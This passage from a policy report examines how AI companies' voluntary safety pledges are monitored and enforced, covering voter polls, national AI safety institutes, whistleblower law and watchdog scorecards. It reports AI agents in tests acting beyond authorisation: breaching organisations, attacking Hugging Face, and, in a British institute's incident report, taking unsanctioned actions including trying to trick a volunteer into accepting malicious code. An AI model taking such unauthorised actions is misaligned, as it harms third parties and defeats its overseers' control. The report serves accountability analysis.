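The public learned of other break-ins much later, from the developer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. There may be many more incidents that outsiders never noticed. California, which has since sued OpenAI, says the company admitted that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed or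 outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the figure is right, many of these incidents either harmed no one outside the company or harmed someone who didn't know or didn't speak up.

### What voters fear and what they vote on

In a poll that ended in early October 2026, 62% of American voters agreed that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* also reports that 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. Eighty percent of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation.

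These fears seem to decide few votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the November midterm elections that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. His party had reason to play the subject down, since its president had championed data centres. But his figure is close to the 3% of voters who called AI data centres the country's most important issue in an October NBC News poll. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy.

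AI looks much more important in other polls, mainly because their questions are different. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). That question isolates AI, whereas real candidates also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, but a voter can have several major factors. None of these questions directly measures how many people would change their vote over AI, which is the number that matters most to an enforcer.

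The low figures may understate AI's influence. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that even 3% is a big change from 2024, when nobody would have named data centres, and that anger about them feeds into anger about electricity prices. It also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. One explanation is that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue changed what they promised but no longer helped voters choose between them.

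AI matters to about as many voters as climate change does, but concern about it is more evenly spread across the parties. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said that AI was very important to their vote, which put it eleventh out of 16 issues, and 41% said the same of environment and climate policy. Climate was very important to 66% of voters who backed Democratic candidates and 15% of those who backed Republicans, while the figures for AI were 54% and 34%. AI campaigners therefore have less influence over either party than climate campaigners have over the Democrats, whose voters will punish the party for giving up on climate policy.

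Politicians also act on what they believe voters want. In April 2026, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% named the cost of living. They answered before the summer's hacking incidents and the November votes, so the share naming AI might be higher now.

Even 1% of voters can decide a close election if they vote together, though they would face an industry that spends heavily on candidates from both parties. They would also need to agree on what they want. Buchanan's respondents were willing to see Democrats crack down on AI companies, health insurers and drug makers. But Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, found that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters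 still wanted a crackdown*). They felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, which is hard to turn into a demand that a particular company keep a specific promise.

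## National AI safety institutes as monitors

Safety institutes are the public bodies with the best chance of noticing a broken pledge before a disaster, because developers let them test models that few other outsiders have used. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Britain's was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report on AI regulation, treats the name changes as part of a wider move away from the language of safety. Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model, fix it or keep it off the market.

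### How a test works

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement by the company. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. Haven (2024) pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the full text was not public, and that the announcement did not say what would happen if a company ignored the test results. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. An executive order in June 2026 still let each company decide whether to give the government early access to its models.

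The developer then lets the institute use a model before its release, afterward, or both. Developers often weaken or remove safeguards first, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI. The institute wants to know the most the model could do, because a thief or a determined user might get past the safeguards. In a cyber test, for example, testers put an AI agent into a simulated computer network and ask it to find a protected piece of data. They repeat the test many times because an agent that fails once may succeed on another attempt.

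The developer and officials both learn the results. The developer can fix weaknesses before launch, and it decides whether to release the model. Specialists from other American agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had still not released.

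The public learns much less. People often read about government tests in a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its risks and how the company tested it. The British institute publishes some findings itself, but its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports.

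Outsiders may not even know that a test took place. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that lawmakers complained in August 2025 that Google would not confirm whether the institute had tested its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and that Google then said the institute had. In 2024, a House of Commons committee asked the institute to name the unreleased models it had tested, summarise the results and say whether it had requested changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. A complete record of this kind would show when a developer had gone ahead despite a warning. Without one, only the developers and the government see the results, and voters lack the kind of information that forest owners got from the monitoring stations in the acid rain example.

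### Britain, the United States and Japan

Britain's AI Security Institute has by far the most money of the three institutes compared here. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government also set aside £240 million for it in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. CAISI has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

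The difference seems to show in the results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The developers wrote those documents, so the lists may also reflect what they chose to include.

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-backed body that also works on computer security. It has mainly produced guidance, including on how to evaluate AI systems and how to red-team them, or attack them to find weaknesses. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute in October 2025. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate problems and advise companies, but sets no penalties.

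| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Test advanced models and research their risks | Test models, chiefly for national security risks, and act as the industry's main contact in government | Write guidance on evaluating AI and coordinate the work of ministries |
| Money | £66 million a year | About $15 million in 2026 | Comes through its host agency |
| Place in government | Directorate of a ministry | Office inside NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department | Unit of a government-backed agency |
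| Power to demand a model | None | None | None |
| Whose goodwill it needs | Developers' and, in practice, the US government's | Developers' and the White House's | Developers' |

CAISI benefits from being in the same country as most of the leading developers, but it has little protection from its own government. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. On 12 June the government used export controls to block foreigners from using Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology only days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders fought over.

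That episode shows how much a home government can harm a developer at short notice. But the government used an export control, not a penalty for breaking a pledge, and the officials who knew most about the models had only a minor part in the discussion.

### How Britain's access was interrupted

The British institute's early access to models has never been secure. According to Haven, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the institute models before release by June 2024, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had. Access later improved, and in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

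On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

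British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. In October, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not claim that the problem had gone away. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). An institute can therefore lose access even when a developer is willing to cooperate, and any other foreign institute that tests American models runs the same risk.

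### The network of institutes

An institute that cannot get access to a model might rely on an ally that can. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China did not join, although it has since set up a body of its own.

The network's members have mostly worked on methods. They have jointly tested the same models, partly to learn whether different institutes get the same results. This matters for enforcement because a developer could easily dismiss a finding that a second institute failed to reproduce. But the network does not list pledges or review who has kept them.

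In December 2025 the members of the international network of AI safety institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over its coordination. The new name describes the network's technical work well enough, but it makes governments even less likely to use the network to complain that another country's companies have broken their safety pledges.

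According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Australia's government wants to require independent evaluation of frontier models, and a parliamentary committee suggested that developers who train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Tests by the British or American institute could then count toward compliance with Australian law.

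### Testing a model is different from judging a pledge

AI safety institutes measure what models can do, but deciding whether a company has broken a pledge also requires establishing what the company promised, knew and did.

If an institute found that an OpenAI model, with its safeguards off, reached the "High" level for biological weapons in OpenAI's framework, the company could still release it with sufficient safeguards. To prove a breach, the institute would have to show that the released version's safeguards were insufficient by OpenAI's own standard, a judgment OpenAI could easily dispute.

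A company can also break a pledge when its model is safe, for example by skipping a test it promised to run. The institute's own test would find nothing wrong with the model, and the institute might never learn that the company had skipped its test.

Other breaches can be detected without testing. An institute could have checked in an afternoon which Seoul signatories had failed to publish a safety framework. Yet as of December 2026, no institute appears to have publicly declared that any company broke a Seoul commitment. In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but DeepSeek never signed the commitments.

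In July 2025 a member of parliament asked the British government what assessment it had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." She added that the institute had ongoing discussions with all major developers about their frameworks, and she welcomed one that Google had recently published. In her answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), she did not say whether Google had complied.

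The minister repeated the same two sentences, almost word for word, when asked what the government was doing to make all the signatories honour their commitments (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The institute may have raised concerns in private. But a company has little to fear from further questions if the minister publicly states only an expectation and will not say whether the company met it.

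### What the British institute disclosed in 2026

The institute has shown that it will publish unwelcome findings, including ones about itself. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that AI agents in a cyber test had, without authorisation, taken harmful or potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The staff ended the tests within about an hour.

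The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

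These numbers are weak evidence of how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so the agent believed it could not finish without going beyond them. The institute could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

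The institute reported the incident to GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and contacted other affected parties. It tightened its rules on internet access, began introducing live monitoring of tests, and started checking past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an outside review by METR. In October, Narayan said the government would develop procedures for containing incidents involving AI agents and supporting the people affected (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

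The institute imposed no penalty on Anthropic or OpenAI and did not accuse either of breaking its safety framework. An accusation would have been awkward, because the institute had chosen the conditions in which the agents misbehaved. But a body responsible for judging pledges would also have asked whether the developers had seen similar behaviour in their own tests, and what their frameworks required them to do about it.

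### Partners or inspectors

The argument for keeping institutes as trusted partners is that developers show partners things they would hide from an enforcer. Developers give the institutes unreleased models with the safeguards off, which is more than many laws would require, and they act on the results. In a March 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan credited close collaboration with uncovering many weaknesses in developers' models. A company that expected a fine for each weakness might consult its lawyers first and disclose only what the law required.

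The British government has sounded as if it agrees. It promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role", according to Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government had not done so by November 2026.

Supporters of stronger powers reply that a partner has to stay on good terms with the company it is testing. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the British institute weeks after the institute published its findings about Mythos 5. No public evidence connects the two events, and the restriction covered every organisation outside the United States. Still, an institute that needs access to a company's future models has a reason to be careful about what it says in its findings.

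Critics have argued for years that monitoring without enforcement powers is inadequate. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute said in *Safety first?* that the voluntary approach of Britain's AI safety institute was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for new statutory powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the British safety institute into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight.

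In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed separating technical assessment from enforcement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, warns that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the institute to supply technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the rules. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

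This would spare the institute from punishing its partners, but developers might still withhold information if everything they told it could reach the regulator. Under the Australian committee's partial solution, regulators could not use certain compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, although they could investigate the same events independently and penalise what they found. Similarly, American pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports.

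Even if Britain separated the jobs, nearly all the leading developers would still be based elsewhere. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could then keep the model out of the British market or submit it only just before the British launch, when the company might already have been using it internally for months.

An American inspector would have much greater reach, but Congress has been considering more modest measures. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI oversee licensed outside auditors. Transformer reports that developers would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

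In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This access would reveal more than even a legal right to test a model before release. An institute usually sees a model that the developer has chosen to send, while an embedded evaluator could watch the company train the model, use it internally and decide whether to finish a safety test. The Australian committee says such an evaluator would need "employee-like access".

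## Employees of AI companies

Unlike a safety institute, a developer's staff can know which tests the company skipped, how it uses a model internally and how it decided the remaining risk was acceptable. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its researchers considered important, NPR reports.

Outsiders often have to guess. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, cites several outside experts who thought the attack may have crossed the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. An employee with access to the test records could have judged this much better, although few employees see everything, because developers also keep secrets from their own staff.

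### What each kind of protest costs

Objecting internally is the least disruptive step an employee can take. It takes up little more than a manager's time, and the employee may suffer no consequences, but American employers can dismiss most workers for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the company formally warned him after he sent its board a memo about weak security, and that the memo contributed to his dismissal in 2024. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal.

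A confidential report to an authority can lead to an investigation and a fine for the company. The employee's main worry is that the company will work out who sent the report. Anonymity offers little protection if, for example, only five people knew that a safety test had ended early.

An employee who tells the public that her company has broken a safety pledge can drive away its customers and investors. This is also risky for the employee, who has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. The company can dismiss and sue her, and other employers may hesitate to hire her.

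An employee who resigns gives up her salary and any unvested shares, which are shares she hasn't worked at the company long enough to own. The company loses one skilled person, whom it can usually replace.

A collective letter is less risky for each employee, since a company cannot easily dismiss hundreds of people it needs. It can also help staff at rival companies coordinate. In early 2026, Google and OpenAI employees wrote a joint letter urging limits on military AI because they believed that the US government was telling each company that the other would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's aim of creating "shared understanding and solidarity". But signing takes little effort, and a company can ignore a letter if nobody is ready to do more.

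Refusing to work is the most powerful step employees can take, because a developer can't build models without its researchers. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after about 4,000 employees petitioned against it and about a dozen resigned. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within five days. The crisis had threatened a share sale that would have made many of the employees rich, and they were not defending a safety pledge. No group of staff at a frontier developer appears to have stopped work over a breach of the company's safety framework. American labour law would probably not protect staff who did, since it covers joint action over workers' own pay and conditions.

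### The 2024 dispute over silence

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, and it dropped the terms after the report.

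The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked developers to stop punishing criticism, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with the board and regulators, and tolerate public warnings when those channels failed.

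The letter also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal. Breaking a voluntary pledge was legal too, so an employee who reported it had little protection.

### What the law protects now

California partly closed the gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that the governor signed in September 2025. The EU has extended its general whistleblower rules to its AI Act, and an AI whistleblower bill is before Congress.

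| | California | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection against retaliation since August 2026 | In committee in July 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees | Employees, contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of the law and, for some safety staff, catastrophic dangers | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, unaddressed dangers, and security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI |
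| To whom | Managers and government authorities | The company, national authorities, EU bodies and sometimes the public | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Is a broken voluntary pledge covered? | Yes, if it is in a large developer's published framework | Only if the act also breaches the AI Act | Only if it breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed |

California's law comes closest to protecting someone who reports a broken pledge. Large frontier developers must now comply with their own published frameworks, so breaking one is illegal and any employee can report it. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can also report false statements about a framework, or a major change to it that the company has not publicly justified. But they can't report a company for breaking a promise it never wrote down, and most Seoul signatories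 had not written down when they would halt development.

A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only developer that LawAI could identify from public information as certain to qualify. More developers have probably qualified since then, because newer models tend to use more computing power.

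Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents can also report dangers that don't involve a violation of the law. The danger must be specific and substantial, and the feared catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. LawAI points out that even when a report meets this threshold, the state attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

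The law gives employees useful help in court. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. According to the text on FindLaw, judges considering an emergency order must also weigh the effect of retaliation on other employees. The state's fine for retaliation is a much weaker protection. It is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

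Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The omission is serious because developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Outside evaluators lack protection too. LawAI found no explicit protection for employees who go to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

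The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects more people, because it covers anyone who learned of a breach through work or while applying for a job. It treats acts that defeat a rule's purpose as breaches, and it protects some disclosures to the public, such as when authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

Staff and contractors can also report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models. Its online tool lets them send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office aims to report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, on what it has done. Protection against dismissal depends on the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco could probably use the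 tool but not rely on that protection.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect employees who report a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This wording would probably cover an employee who reported that her company had released a model it had found too dangerous in its own tests, even if no law required the company to hold the model back. The bill would not protect an employee who reported only that her company had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

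According to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in July 2026. *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups have written in support. For now, federal securities law may be more useful. If a developer misleads investors about its safety practices, an employee can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases.

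### The letter that the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list from that day (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. More than 1,300 people had signed by September.

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. But they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with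 a third party checking that every company was doing so.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several Anthropic co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

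A letter that the chief executive signs puts little pressure on the company. This letter asked governments for something new and did not accuse any developer of breaking an existing promise. It may still have made later dissent easier, because hundreds of employees learned that their colleagues and rivals shared their worries. Nearly a quarter of the original signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing even a letter their employers supported.

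### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

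Coxon did not report a broken pledge. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, and that he objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

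Two Anthropic researchers who kept their jobs then publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. The public learned more about the state of safety work from their posts than from Coxon's, and the posts suggest that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of open criticism.

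It is harder to show that the letter or the resignation changed what the companies did. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies paused some training partly in response to growing concern, including the July letter. But *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman gave the Hugging Face breach as the reason for OpenAI's pause. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Coxon's resignation may have encouraged both companies to promise to admit outside evaluators, though the summer's break-ins had already given them reason to do so.

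After Coxon resigned, Florida's attorney general quoted him in asking a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. Coxon's words could help show that insiders were alarmed, but they are poor evidence that OpenAI broke a particular promise, because he didn't describe one.

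### Shares, departures and trade secrets

Most frontier developers pay staff partly in shares, so an employee can lose money if her company keeps its promises. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of shares and reports that her company skipped a test. If the resulting delay cuts the company's value by 4%, she loses $200,000 even if nobody retaliates. By comparison, the safeguard in the earlier example was worth about $1.50 a year to her as a member of the public.

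In September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The company seems to recognise that employees' financial stakes could conflict with safety. One applicant told Axios that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Applicants can easily guess the right answer, so the question does little to screen them.

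Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as publicly. His example shows that money doesn't silence everyone, but giving up shares was probably easier after four months than it would have been after four years.

Resignations also leave fewer people inside the company who might object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, so it loses its strongest critics. If 8 people in a safety team of 20 would report a broken pledge and 4 of them resign, the share of the team who would report it falls from 40% to 25%. Those who leave can speak more freely, but what they know soon goes out of date.

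Some employees move to a developer they consider more careful. Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article in the Greek outlet Reporter.gr that relays the Wall Street Journal. If many researchers do the same, the least careful companies will have the fewest employees willing to report them.

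Trade secret law limits what the remaining critics can prove publicly. The best evidence of a broken pledge would be test results, internal messages or records of a release decision, and a company could sue an employee who published them. A 2016 federal law lets Americans give trade secrets to officials or lawyers in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't cover giving them to a newspaper, or reporting a broken promise that no law required the company to keep. Voters may therefore never see documents that an employee can show an attorney general, so her public warnings consist mostly of opinion.

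## Campaign groups, researchers and journalists

Campaign groups, academics and journalists can speak out at less risk than a developer's employees, who could lose their jobs for revealing that the company skipped a safety test. But outsiders know less than employees do and must rely mostly on what companies publish. They usually take a vague promise, decide what evidence would show that a company had kept it, and then look for that evidence.

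### Thirty questions from eight promises

For example, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

In one of the eight commitments, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, protect children and manage AI's risks. A single yes or no answer couldn't cover all of these, so the researchers split the commitment into four questions, such as whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. They did the same with the other seven, keeping to the original wording, for a total of 30 questions.

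They then decided what would count as a yes. To pass the question about trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team in its documents and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed.

Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies and gave a source and a quotation for every answer. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. When the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the answer.

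The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 yeses out of 30 (83%), and Apple did worst, with four (13%). The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. That average counts Palantir, a data analysis company, as a zero, but Palantir has full marks in a table in the same paper, which would raise the average to 23%. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero in this area.

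### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept that part of its promise. The company may have broken the promise or kept it without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to publish details about how it guards its model weights that could help thieves. The low score on weights is therefore weak evidence of poor security, and mostly shows that outsiders can't tell how well the weights are guarded.

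Passing scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them passed automatically because they didn't make models that produce either. Meta earned its point on protecting children by working with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

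The two raters initially agreed on 75.6% of the answers. Two people guessing at random, each saying yes 53% of the time, would agree on about 50%, so the raters got only about half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments.

In the acid rain example, pressure worked only if voters were more likely to blame a government that broke its promise than one that kept it. Critics who score silence as failure will blame some companies that kept their promises. Those companies can easily escape blame by publishing what they did, so this kind of scoring rewards disclosure more than safety.

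Better disclosure would still help. The researchers suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did about each part. They praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about them, though they don't vouch for everything on it. They also found that some companies overstated how well they had kept their commitments. Meta, for example, counted publishing material that anyone could read as keeping its promise to share information with governments and other companies.

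### Letter grades

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded companies on their Seoul commitments in February 2025, just after the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. It found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of their promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than the Seoul commitments. Its July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including benchmark results, military work and whistleblowing policies. The institute collects the evidence, and seven outside experts grade the companies in the areas they know best. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator.

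| | White House study | Seoul tracker | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Eight commitments from 2023, split into 30 questions | Seoul promises on safety frameworks | The institute's own 37 indicators |
| Who scores | Two researchers, then the whole team where they differ | The watchdog itself | Seven outside experts |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications | Companies' published policies | Publications, press reports, test results and a company survey |
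| Disagreement between raters | Initial agreement of 75.6% | Not measured; its creator called the grades one opinionated take | Hidden, because individual grades are confidential |
| Highest and lowest | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% | Anthropic B-, six companies F | Anthropic C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

The index's average grades can hide disagreement among the experts. A B and a D average to the same grade as two Cs, and readers can't tell which the experts gave. The experts did disagree about how to grade companies that publish almost nothing on governance. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

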